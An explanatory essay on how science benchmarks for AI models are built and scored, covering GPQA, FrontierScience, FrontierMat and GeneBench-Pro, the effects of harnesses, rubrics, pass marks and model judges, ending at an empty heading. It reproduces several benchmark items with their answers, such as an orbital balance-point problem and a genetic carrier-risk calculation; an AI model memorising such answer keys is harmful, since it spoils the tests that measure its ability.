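# Well-defined problems, open-ended research and the limits of text-only scientific tests of AI

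## Well-defined problems, open-ended research and how answers are scored

Large language models are AI programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. The companies that build them and outside groups mainly use written exams to track how much science the models can do. Such an exam is called a benchmark. It has a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, so testers can give every model the same work and compare the results. On some science benchmarks, the best models now score higher than the specialists who answered the same questions. How much we can infer from these scores about a model's ability to do research depends on how closely research resembles an exam question.

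### What makes a problem well defined

A simple microbiology problem is to find how many bacteria a culture contains after two hours if it starts with 1,000 and doubles every 20 minutes. Two hours is six doublings, so the answer is 1,000 × 2⁶ = 64,000. The problem statement contains everything the solver needs except textbook knowledge. Whoever set the problem has already worked out the answer, and anyone can compare a reply with it in a second.

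Each of these properties can go missing while the other two stay:

- *No complete statement.* A teacher holds back the doubling time and hands over raw readings of the culture's cloudiness instead. She knows the true figure from a separate cell count, so there is still one right number. But the solver must decide which stretch of the curve counts as steady growth, and whether an odd reading is a bubble or a fact.
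- *No known answer.* The task is to find a growth medium in which this strain doubles in 18 minutes. Nobody has the recipe, and perhaps there is none, yet anyone can test a proposal overnight.
- *No cheap check.* The task is to explain, in a page, why the cells stop dividing when the sugar runs out. Specialists know the answer, but one of them has to read the page.

Take away all three and what remains is something like "What should the laboratory find out about this strain next?"

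A well-defined problem is a task whose statement contains what the solver needs and whose answer a tester can check against a known solution or by a mechanical test. A problem that nobody has solved is still well defined if a machine can check whether a solution is correct, which is often the case in mathematics. In an open-ended research task, the solver must choose the method, the evidence or the goal, and no single answer key determines success. Many tasks fall between the two.

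Test writers turn the first definition into practical rules. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a written science test from the AI company OpenAI, requires each short-answer question to supply every variable and unit that the answer depends on. The answer must be a single number, a formula or a short phrase.

People often use "open-ended" loosely for anything hard, long or new, which makes it harder to explain later why scores fell. A very hard problem can still be closed, like the questions in an international physics olympiad. Converting ten thousand readings from one unit to another is long but closed. New questions can be closed too. Wang and colleagues had their contributors write new questions to reduce the risk that a model had already been trained on them, and each short-answer question still has one right answer. Deciding which of two failed experiments to repeat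 first is open-ended because it has no answer key, even though it may take only a minute and no advanced theory.

Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly separates the features of older benchmarks. It describes them as text-only, easy to grade, short, and limited to areas where human experts still outperformed AI, and proposes relaxing one of these constraints at a time. This is also good experimental practice, because if a tester makes the tasks longer, newer and harder to grade all at once, a lower score does not show which change caused it.

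### Four ways to score an answer

Of the scoring methods, exact match takes the least work. In the runs behind Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, each model had to finish with a set phrase and the letter of its choice. A short search pattern picked out the letter, which was then compared with the key. This takes no judgment, so two testers will give the same reply the same mark. But a lucky guess gets full credit, and a right answer in the wrong format gets none. Exact match works even less well for formulas, because x/2 and 0.5x are the same quantity written as different strings. For their short answers, Wang and colleagues therefore had a second language model decide whether the reply and the key were equivalent.

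A program can check answers without an answer key. The tester writes code that runs the solver's answer and tests whether it works, for example whether a simulation reproduces a given curve or a proof checker accepts a formal proof. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, relies on automatic checking. The weakness is that an answer can pass by exploiting a gap in the tester's code.

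For free-form answers, testers use a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry some credit. On the page about the starving bacteria, one point might go to naming the exhausted sugar and another to saying what happens inside the cell. Specialists' time is expensive, so a language model, called the model judge, usually does the marking. Wang and colleagues, who use one, say that a rubric is less objective than a check on a single expression and depends on the judge's ability. Even with a better judge, a solver who takes a good route may lose points because the rubric's writer, who worked before seeing the answers, did not foresee it.

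That leaves expert review, in which people who know the field read the work and judge its quality. Reviewers can credit an idea that nobody expected, and they can notice when a tidy analysis answers the wrong question. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

The easier an answer is to verify, the less room the question leaves for open-ended work, a trade-off that Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their own design. Scoring also becomes less precise as tasks become more open, so part of any drop in scores between tests, or of any good result, may come from the marking.

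### Agents and harnesses

A multiple-choice question needs one prompt and one reply. Most scientific work takes many steps, so to test it, testers turn the model into an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as code, files and web search. The model writes a command, software executes it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget.

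The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images by Artificial Analysis, another company that evaluates models, the harness lets every model run code and inspect the pictures. The harness sometimes has a very large effect on scores. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar abstract puzzle environments that a solver has to learn by acting in them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action. The same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it in its own harness, which keeps the reasoning and summarises older material instead of cutting it off. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used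 its developer's settings, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

A score measures a model and its harness together, so neither figure in such a pair is the "true" one. A comparison between two models means little unless both use the same harness or each uses the best one available. An agent that does badly at a research task might have done well with a better harness.

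Even a test without tools is sensitive to its set-up. Epoch AI ran a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on a multiple-choice science test and found a mean score of 55%, give or take 3 points, while the model's developer had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings, though it could not say exactly which.

### GPQA, from 39% to 96%

That multiple-choice test was GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). PhD-level experts wrote its questions in physics, chemistry and biology and tried to make them hard to answer with a web search. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Skilled non-experts with web access scored only 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

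One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver must choose which of four energy gaps is wide enough to tell them apart. The energy of a short-lived state is blurred by roughly ħ/τ, the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. The solver needs to know some physics and which part of it applies, but the question supplies the numbers and has one correct answer.

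When GPQA was released in November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, against an expert baseline of 70%, according to Wang and colleagues. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) gives a more exact 92.4%, which is OpenAI's own figure for the hard subset, GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's score on Diamond as 96.0%.

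Developers choose their own settings, and OpenAI's table takes the best result at any level of reasoning effort, so an outside check is welcome. Vals AI ran many models on Diamond with the same prompts:

| Model | Score on GPQA Diamond, runs by Vals AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 50.3% |
| o1 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% |

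Vals AI's list stops on 1 September 2026, just before Astra. Five models, including models from Anthropic and Google, appear in both that list and OpenAI's table, and the two figures for each model differ by less than one percentage point. The climb therefore does not depend on who runs the test.

Astra's score of 96.0% on Diamond also leaves the test little room to measure further progress. It means 190 of the 198 questions right and eight wrong. The usual estimate of sampling error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, which gives about 1.4 points. In OpenAI's table, the small and cheap Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.7 points behind Astra, well within that error. The answer key may also contain errors. LabIndex, an unsigned catalogue of benchmarks and so a weak source, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions could be invalid. That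 would be about 16 questions, twice as many as Astra missed, so either the estimate is too high or models have become good at picking the expected answer to a faulty question.

A benchmark in this state is called saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation. Developers have also shifted their attention to other tests. OpenAI released a newer model on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* supports its claim that this is the best model for scientists with two other tests, one on scientific work at a computer terminal and one on biological data and simulated experiments.

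On GPQA, "expert level" means that a model picks the expected option more often than people with PhD-level training did. The human baseline is less certain than the single figure of 70% suggests. Artificial Analysis gives 65%. LabIndex also gives 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts later recognised, and 81.3% for experts on the Diamond subset. The best models of 2026 score above all of these figures, so the choice of baseline affects only the size of their lead.

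The phrase does not mean that a model can do an expert's job. One reason is that the test gives four options, so a solver can work by elimination, which a researcher without a list of possible answers can't do. A less obvious reason is how the questions in Diamond were selected. Expert validators answered each one correctly, and at most one in three non-experts did. This is a sensible way to get difficult questions with unambiguous answers, but it also filters out many of the questions on which competent specialists disagree, and working scientists spend their time on those. A score of 96% shows that models have a great deal of graduate-level science available and can reason with it over a few steps, but it doesn't show whether they would have known which question to ask.

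### Two claims

The first claim to test is that models that do as well as experts on well-defined problems do much worse on more open tasks, where they must choose the method, weigh the evidence or decide what to investigate next. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) reach this view in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI in research that covers work up to June 2026. They find that AI is strongest on structured tasks with an external check, and that performance drops sharply on open-ended tasks that call for novelty, unwritten field knowledge, long chains of reasoning or scientific judgment. This description is plausible, but it does not separate openness from length and novelty. To attribute the drop to openness, one would want to compare tasks of roughly similar length and novelty, and to rule out the scoring and the harness as explanations.

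The second claim is that written tests cannot show how a model would do in a laboratory, where the work depends on images, physical skill and the results of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues concede this about their own benchmark, which is text-only and involves no wet lab, meaning a laboratory where people or robots handle physical samples. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might be poor at open-ended work done entirely on a computer, or it might turn out to be useful in a laboratory in ways that no written test would have predicted.

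## Olympiad questions and research sub-problems in one written test

OpenAI released FrontierScience in December 2025 with two sets of questions on physics, chemistry and biology. The Olympiad set contains well-defined problems with short answers. The Research set contains research sub-problems, which are bounded parts of a research project. Someone else states each sub-problem, and the solver answers it in writing. GPT-5.2, the best model in OpenAI's first round of tests, scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set.

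Openness may not explain why the models scored much lower on the more open set. One team built both sets and the same models answered them, but the sets also differ in how long and specialised the questions are, how answers earn marks and what counts as a pass. Any of these differences could lower a score even if openness had no effect.

### How OpenAI built the two sets

The Olympiad questions came from 42 former medallists and national team coaches, who hold 108 olympiad medals between them. Wang and colleagues asked them for new problems at least as hard as those at the international competitions. The Research tasks came from 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who wrote within their own specialities and aimed for tasks that would take a PhD researcher at least three to five hours.

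Every question went through creation, review, resolution and revision. The writer submitted a full-credit solution with each question. At least one independent expert checked each Olympiad question, and at least two checked each Research question, because the team considered rubrics a newer and less precise way to mark. If a writer and a reviewer could not agree, they dropped the question. In a final review, the team selected 100 of more than 500 Olympiad questions and 60 of more than 200 Research questions for public release, with 20 of the Research questions in each science. OpenAI keeps the rest private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

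The writers also tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models. They had to change any Olympiad problem that a model solved, and they discarded or heavily reworked any Research problem on which a model scored highly. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the test against OpenAI's models relative to others.

The filter also affects the comparison between the two sets. If a set excludes questions that current models can answer, the first scores on it will be low, however open or closed the questions are. Stricter filtering of the Research set would therefore widen the gap by itself. Wang and colleagues do not say how many questions the filter removed from each set.

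For the published scores, the models worked without web browsing. Each model made 20 independent attempts at the Olympiad set and 30 at the Research set, and its score is the average. GPT-5 marked all the answers.

### One question of each kind

A physics problem from the Olympiad set concerns two bodies that orbit their common centre of mass. In a frame that rotates with them, both are at rest, a distance R apart. A third body lies on the line through them, on the negative side of the centre of mass. The solver must find where it stays at rest in this frame, in terms of R and α, the second body's share of the first two bodies' total mass. The solver may ignore terms beyond first order in α.

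At that place the outward centrifugal push balances the inward pull of the two bodies. If r is the third body's distance from the centre in units of R, the balance is

r = (1 − α)/(r − α)² + α/(r + 1 − α)².

With α = 0 this gives r = 1. For a small α, we can write r = 1 + δ and keep only first-order terms. The equation becomes 1 + δ = 1 + 5α/4 − 2δ, so δ = 5α/12, and the answer is x = −R(1 + 5α/12). There are three balance points on the line, but for a small α the condition x < 0 leaves only one. GPT-5 grades answers by comparing the final expression with the key, so an answer with sound reasoning and an error in the last line scores zero.

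OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a chemistry question from the Research set, with a sample response and part of the rubric. The question is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped dyes made of four units bridged by nitrogen atoms. The solver must explain how changes to these nitrogens in a nickel phthalocyanine affect its electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and explain the synthesis that makes such changes possible.

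The rubric has ten points. One is for explaining that the traditional synthesis closes the ring in a single step and so gives chemists little control over the bridges. The sample response earns that point in full, and half a point each for its accounts of magnetic resonance signals and electrochemistry. It gets nothing for reactivity or for the synthesis, where the rubric requires a particular reaction with a sulphur compound and the effect of potassium, caesium or sodium ions on the product. That makes two of the five points for which OpenAI shows a mark, so the response would need all five remaining points to reach seven.

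The question mentions neither the sulphur compound nor the metal ions. The sample response also missed half-points for the number of electrons that circulate around the ring. An ordinary phthalocyanine has 18, and the rubric's criteria concern altered rings with 16 and 17. The question does not give those two numbers, and the response suggested 20 or 22. A chemist would have to know these compounds to get this right without guessing. So at least some of the difficulty lies in knowing particular results rather than in choosing a method or weighing evidence.

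A plasma physics question in the same set is closed in a different way. The solver must derive the frequencies of waves in a magnetised plasma whose electrons are hotter in one direction than another. Most of the rubric consists of equations, each with one correct form. Apart from its length, the question is close to a well-defined problem.

Wang and colleagues list constrained problem-solving first among the test's limitations. Much of research is proposing new directions and hypotheses, while their questions mainly test the reasoning needed to complete a given task. They say this limitation is inherent in any question-and-answer test that a machine can grade. The Research set is therefore only a modest step towards open-ended work, so the fall from 77% to 25% is surprisingly large.

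### The size of the gap

Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set, about level with GPT-5.2. Other companies' models also do much worse on the research set. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports scores of 71% on the Olympiad set and 18% on the research set for Claude Opus 4.5, and 66.2% and 16% for Grok 4. The three models with scores on both sets, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4, each scored 50 to 53 percentage points lower on the research set.

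Luck in the choice of questions cannot explain a difference of that size. The standard error, calculated as for GPQA, is at most 4.2 points for 77% on 100 questions and 5.6 points for 25% on 60. These are upper limits because the repeated attempts reduce the luck within each question. The standard error of the 52-point difference is therefore at most about 7 points.

Differences within the Research set are much less certain. GPT-5 and the newer GPT-5.2 both scored 25%, while GPT-5.1, released between them, scored about 19%. The 6-point gap is roughly one standard error, although Wang and colleagues call the result surprising. The error on the difference may be smaller because the models answered the same questions. Each science has only 20 Research questions, so the error for a single science is close to 10 points.

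With that caution, the results by subject give some reason to doubt that openness is the main cause of low scores. Models did best in chemistry on both sets, but on the Research set they did worst in physics. If openness were the main cause, one would expect relatively high physics scores, at least if the other physics rubrics resemble the one for the plasma question. The transcripts also support this doubt, because Wang and colleagues found errors of logic, calculation and fact, and poor understanding of niche concepts, all of which could occur on a closed problem.

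More reasoning also helped on both sets. When GPT-5.2 used more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), its score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. Gains in percentage points are hard to compare between high and low scores, so it helps to look at the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), which rose by about 60% on the Olympiad set and 50% on the Research set. There is therefore little sign that the Research questions need an ability that longer reasoning does not supply. OpenAI's older o3 was an exception to the overall pattern, doing marginally worse on the Research set at high reasoning effort than at medium effort.

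### What a pass mark of seven does

A Research answer passes if it earns at least seven of the ten points, and the published score is the share of answers that pass. An answer with 6.5 points therefore adds no more to the score than a blank one.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and that a model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. The share of answers that pass is then

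P = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k criteria out of ten.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average points out of 10 | Share of answers with 7 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 17% |
| 54% | 5.4 | 25% |
| 58% | 5.8 | 33% |
| 60% | 6.0 | 38% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 65% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 78% |

A model can therefore have a pass rate of 25% even when its answers earn more than half the points on average. A model that met 75% of the criteria instead of 54% would score about the same on the Research set as GPT-5.2 did on the Olympiad set.

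This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the criteria are independent, which is certainly false for some questions. In the plasma problem, several equations follow from an earlier one, so a mistake near the start loses several points. In the extreme case, where a model meets either all ten criteria or none, a pass rate of 25% means an average of only 2.5 points. Without any assumption about the criteria, the average could lie anywhere from 1.75 points (a quarter of the answers earn exactly seven and the others nothing) to just under 7.75 (a quarter are perfect and the others fall just short of seven). Wang and colleagues mention average rubric points as a possible future score. Publishing those averages would show how good the failed answers were.

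Average marks are sometimes much higher than pass rates. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), which tests whether agents can complete scientific workflows, reports an average score of 87.6 in analytical chemistry, where only one system completed any tasks and its pass rate was 4%. In another field, an average score reached 94.9, but no system passed any tasks.

The Olympiad set is also scored all-or-nothing, since only the final answer counts. Neither percentage measures the average quality of the work, so replacing 25% with 54% and subtracting that from 77% would not give the true gap. The calculation shows only that 25% and 77% are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much worse the models' science was.

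### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5 marked both sets. It compared two short expressions for each Olympiad answer, but for each Research answer it had to read a long text and decide how many points each part deserved. OpenAI instructed it to treat the rubric as "the gold standard" even where it judged the answer right and the rubric wrong. This should make the marking more consistent, but it prevents GPT-5 from making up for a gap in the rubric.

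Wang and colleagues admit that rubrics are less objective, but cite as safeguards the reviews, strict rules for writing criteria and a requirement that human and model marks differ by no more than half a point overall. They say the two sets of marks did not differ meaningfully, but they publish no rate of agreement.

Near a pass mark, small differences in marking can greatly change how many answers pass. With the imaginary model that meets each criterion 54% of the time, a judge who added one point to every answer would pass 48% of them, and a judge who subtracted one would pass 9%.

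*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics test in which agents carry out research tasks, reports that human assessors agreed with the automatic grading on 81.8% of a selection of criteria, and on 75.9% of the criteria tied to whether the agent had settled the research question. Some of the disagreements may be the humans' mistakes. If a judge did get 18% of the criteria wrong at random, the pass rate of a model that truly meets 54% of them would fall only from 25% to 22%, while the pass rate of a much better model, one that truly meets 80%, would fall from 88% to 63%.

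Random marking errors of this size would therefore explain very little of the 25%, though they would limit the scores of stronger models later. Wang and colleagues write that the Research set probably has a lower "noise ceiling" than the Olympiad set, which means that even excellent answers would fall further short of 100%.

Reliance on a single judge raises another problem, which more questions cannot solve. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of chatbot answers by nine model judges, each of which scored answers from 0 to 5. A judge may consistently favour the style of one system. If so, it will favour that system on the next thousand questions as well. Anand expresses this as a limit on reliability. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

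σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²),

where σₛ² is the variance that comes from real differences between systems and σₛⱼ² is the variance that comes from judges' preferences for particular systems. A common threshold for acceptable reliability is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges and just under 0.80 across the six current ones. The other three sets of questions passed the threshold with the six current judges, so a single judge is sometimes good enough.

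Anand did not test FrontierScience, whose detailed rubrics leave a judge less freedom than a general scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a template with reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3, which suggests that such detail helps. However, GPT-5 graded its own answers in FrontierScience, and its tie with GPT-5.2 could be due to bias towards its own answers or to sampling error. Either would mainly affect the ranking of models and could hardly explain a 50-point gap that also appears for Claude and Grok.

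Faulty questions and evaluation procedures can produce gaps that large. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited several physics tests and regraded the answers. On CMT-Benchmark, a test in condensed-matter theory, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score then rose from 61.00% to 87.24%.

Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 problems from CritPt, a test of unpublished research-level physics problems. The auditors did not have the official solutions, so they worked out their own for 56 problems. The same model scored 82.59% on those before the auditors had repaired any of the questions. The two scores cover different selections of problems, but the auditors attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation.

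FrontierScience has different questions and reviewers, so this evidence doesn't justify adding 50 points to its Research scores. But a low score on research-level questions is weak evidence of a model's limits until independent experts have checked the marking.

### The missing human score

Wang and colleagues did not have people sit the test. They leave this to future work and suggest that specialists in each question's field might solve it and agree on a baseline. This would be expensive, since every question would need several specialists for perhaps half a day.

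Without such a baseline, neither score can be used to compare models with experts. The writer of a Research question could earn ten points because they wrote the rubric, but another chemist without a library might score well below seven on the phthalocyanine question. If most specialists did, the fall from 77% to 25% would reflect the difficulty of the questions more than a weakness in the models. The result would be much stronger evidence of a weakness in AI if specialists outside the writing team usually passed.

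### Later scores

Developers have since reported higher scores on the Research set. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists 33.0% for GPT-5.4 and 36.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro, against 25.2% for GPT-5.2. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-5.2, so the Research set can still separate models that older tests cannot. Meta reports 38% for Muse Spark running several agents in parallel. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report from another developer, claims the highest Research score in its own comparison, also with a team of agents.

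The developers reported all these results themselves, and some are hard to compare with the original scores because they come from teams of agents. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark have since come out, so 38% is not an estimate of what the best systems can do now. Even so, the scores rose quickly, which suggests that the Research set doesn't measure a fixed inability to handle open questions. The pass mark probably exaggerates how fast the models improved. If the criteria were independent, raising the success rate on each one from 54% to 60% would be enough to raise the score from 25% to 38%.

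### Checkable questions that models also fail

If openness were the main reason for low scores, models should do well on questions from current research whose answers a program can check. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 such questions about materials, from aircraft composites to semiconductors. Each multiple-choice question describes a real study, and the solver must infer a withheld result or choose the conclusions that the evidence supports. An answer that matches the key exactly gets full credit, an incomplete answer with no wrong options gets half, and an answer with any wrong option gets zero.

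GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 58.4%), the best of the five general-purpose models whose answers Chen and colleagues compared question by question. All five models solved the same 105 questions, and another 129 were solved by none of them. A program marked the answers by comparing letters with a key, so marking by a model judge cannot explain these failures. The questions also didn't require solvers to choose a research goal or design an experiment. Evidently, questions can be too hard for the best models of late 2026 without being open-ended in that sense.

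Some of these questions are not especially hard, though, because the solver can work them out from the information given. One gives the strength of carbon-fibre laminates before and after damp heat, including an impact-damaged sample. The damaged sample's failure load fell from 59.20 to 42.91 kilonewtons, so it kept 72.5%, and the solver only has to calculate such percentages and compare them. The model whose answers Chen and colleagues print got this question right.

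Another question is about the strength of braided composites at two braiding angles. At 20 degrees, a five-directional braid withstood 507 megapascals and a six-directional braid 496. At 40 degrees, the five-directional braid withstood 290, and the solver must estimate the figure for the six-directional one. If its strength fell in the same proportion, it would be about 284, and the model chose the nearest option, 250. The measured value was 328, so the right answer was 330. The question has a known answer that is easy to check, but the information given does not determine it. A sensible researcher could make the same mistake and would then run the experiment.

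On questions with several correct options, 83% of the five models' errors included at least one finding that the study did not support. Astra made this error less often but left out correct options more often. In a question about a graphene-reinforced copper alloy, it calculated one contribution to the strength but did not infer the total, on the grounds that "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". Chen and colleagues concede that this contribution alone does not establish the total. A cautious scientist might well have stopped there too, but the test gives no credit for doing so.

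Chen and colleagues raised a small open model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, level with Astra, by training it further on materials papers and questions. Some of the training questions used the same formats as the test, so part of the gain may come from practice at this kind of exam. But the result fits the idea that much of the difficulty lies in knowing the field, as it seems to in the phthalocyanine question.

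FrontierMat also shows that comparing two sets of questions can mislead when their answer formats differ. Astra scored 66.3% on questions that require linking different physical scales, such as the arrangement of fibres and the strength of a whole part, and 45.5% on questions confined to one scale. However, more of the questions that link scales have just one correct option. When Chen and colleagues compared questions of the same format and from the same kind of source, the five models instead scored 8.7 points lower on average on those that link scales. In FrontierScience, every Olympiad answer is short and every Research answer is long and graded with a rubric, so no comparison of this kind can separate the effect of answer format from the effect of openness.

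## Analysing messy data when the right answer is known

A better test of openness would leave the method open but keep the answer as easy to check as an olympiad answer. OpenAI built such a test, GeneBench-Pro, for genetics and related fields. Each of its 129 problems gives an agent data files, a few sentences of background and a quantity to estimate. The agent has to work out how to estimate the quantity from the files, and a short program then checks the answer. Li and Ho explain in *GeneBench-Pro* (2026) that they chose quantities that would inform a real decision, such as which gene to pursue as a drug target.

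### How invented data fixes the answer

Real data often allow more than one good analysis. Two competent geneticists may discard samples at different quality thresholds and get different numbers without either being wrong. If a test writer takes an old dataset and accepts only the result of one analysis, the test will fail some good work. The problem gets worse as analyses get longer. Suppose an analysis has six steps, and at each step a sound analyst has a 15% chance of making a reasonable choice that the writer did not foresee. An analyst who made no mistakes would then pass only 0.85⁶, or 38%, of the time. Li and Ho argue that existing biology tests may look difficult partly for this reason.

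The designers invent the data by writing a program that generates the patients, their genes and their measurements, so they know every cause at work in the dataset. They can then plant faults, such as swapped ancestry labels or a bad batch of measurements, and know exactly how each fault distorts the result.

The number in the answer key may differ slightly from the one the designers put into the program. If the program gives a gene variant an effect of 0.30, chance might leave an effect of 0.27 in the sample, and a perfect analyst would find 0.27. The designers therefore get the key by running the correct analysis on the same files the agent receives.

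The designers also try to ensure that solvers fail for real mistakes and not for reasonable differences in analysis. Where the solver has to discard bad samples, nearby thresholds should all lead to the same graded result. The designers rerun the analysis with plausible mistakes and check that each one moves the answer well outside the accepted range. An agent passes only if every quantity it reports is within range.

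This works only if the designers have thought of the valid alternatives, and at first they missed some. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems. In one, the reference solution was presented as using a standard method for estimating the genetic correlation between two traits, but it ran an unweighted regression where the method requires weights. A solver who applied the method properly could have failed. Another problem, one of ten public case studies in OpenAI's *Innerhalb von Genebench-Pro* (2026), concerns an invented drug for tumours in which a DNA rearrangement has switched on a particular gene. A reviewer noticed that the materials given to the agent did not make the role of the rearrangement clear, so an agent could reasonably have counted tumours that merely had extra copies of the gene. OpenAI corrected both problems and withdrew two others.

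That leaves 47 of the 129 problems without outside review. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.1% of the time on those 47 and 25.7% on the reviewed problems. If faulty answer keys were the main reason for low scores, we would expect models to do worse on the unreviewed problems. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI did not choose the problems for review at random and also asked reviewers how to make them harder.

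Invented data also let outsiders check whether an agent uses the files. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes edits that change the right answer to four of the public problems in a known way. In a problem about lines bred from several founders, the edit moves a high value from founder F5 to F2, so an agent that still names F5 did not get its answer from the edited data.

### From raw tables to a couple's risk

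Li and Ho illustrate the design with an invented recessive disease. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty gene, in which case the risk is one in four. The agent must estimate the risk that a couple's child will have the disease. One member of the couple is of African ancestry and has tested negative, and the other comes from a list of potential partners. The agent receives five tables: the screened adults, the potential partners, control samples of known status, a description of what the test detects, and the raw readings.

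A negative result lowers the chance that someone is a carrier but does not remove it. In the simplest case, the remaining chance is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the share of carriers in the group, s is the share of carriers whom the test detects, and f is the share of non-carriers whom it wrongly flags. The couple's risk is this figure times the share of carriers among the partners, times one quarter.

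The formula is standard, and the hard part is finding the right numbers to put into it. Some readings come from a duplicated stretch of DNA that looks like the harmful deletion, and an agent that counts them will find too many carriers. Some markers sit on the same copy of a chromosome and should together count only once. Only some of the partners have test results, and those partners are not typical of the whole list.

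The test also misses more of the deletions in people of African ancestry, so the average detection rate across all groups is too high for this person. Suppose, for example, that 20% of the group are carriers and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects 90% of carriers, someone who tests negative still has a 2.4% chance of being a carrier. If it detects 80%, the chance is 4.8%.

The right answers are 3.96% for the person who tested negative and 0.277% for the couple, which together imply that about 28% of the potential partners are carriers. A wrong choice at any of these points makes the final number wrong, even if the rest of the analysis is perfect. Li and Ho call such choices decision points, and their problems have between 3 and 13 of them, with a median of 6.

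### Scores below one in three

The agents had standard statistical and genetics software but no internet access. Most models made ten attempts at each problem, but Claude Opus 4.8 and the models in OpenAI's Pro mode made five.

| Model | Average pass rate | 95% confidence interval | Problems never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 2.7–7.4% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 5.1–11.6% | 70.5% |
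| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 6.0–12.1% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2–16.1% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0–21.2% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5–35.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Pro mode | 31.5% | 24.3–38.9% | 55.8% |

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), GPT-5 scored below 5% when the company began building GeneBench, the first version of the test. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the improvement since then. GPT-5.6 Sol passed nearly six times as often as GPT-5.2 while using fewer tokens per attempt, about 33,000 at its highest setting compared with 52,000 for GPT-5.2.

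The last column helps to explain how the models fail. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 28.7% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would fail all ten attempts at a given problem 3.4% of the time (0.713¹⁰), leaving four or five problems unsolved. It actually left 59. Most of the failures are therefore not random slips, and taking the most common answer from repeated runs would not solve many of these problems. Either the model keeps making wrong choices on them, or some of the answer keys are still wrong.

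In an OpenAI survey, the reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours. Li and Ho give a wider range of 10 to 40 hours. Neither source reports a timed attempt or a human pass rate. One reviewer, the geneticist Alexander Strudwick Young, said a graduate student would have found the problems he saw challenging without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor. Perhaps many specialists working alone would fail them too.

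OpenAI points out that the computing for a problem costs several dollars, while 20 to 40 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour costs $4,000 to $8,000. This comparison overstates the saving, because a real dataset has no answer key. If fewer than one answer in three is right and nobody can tell which, an expert still has to redo much of the work.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

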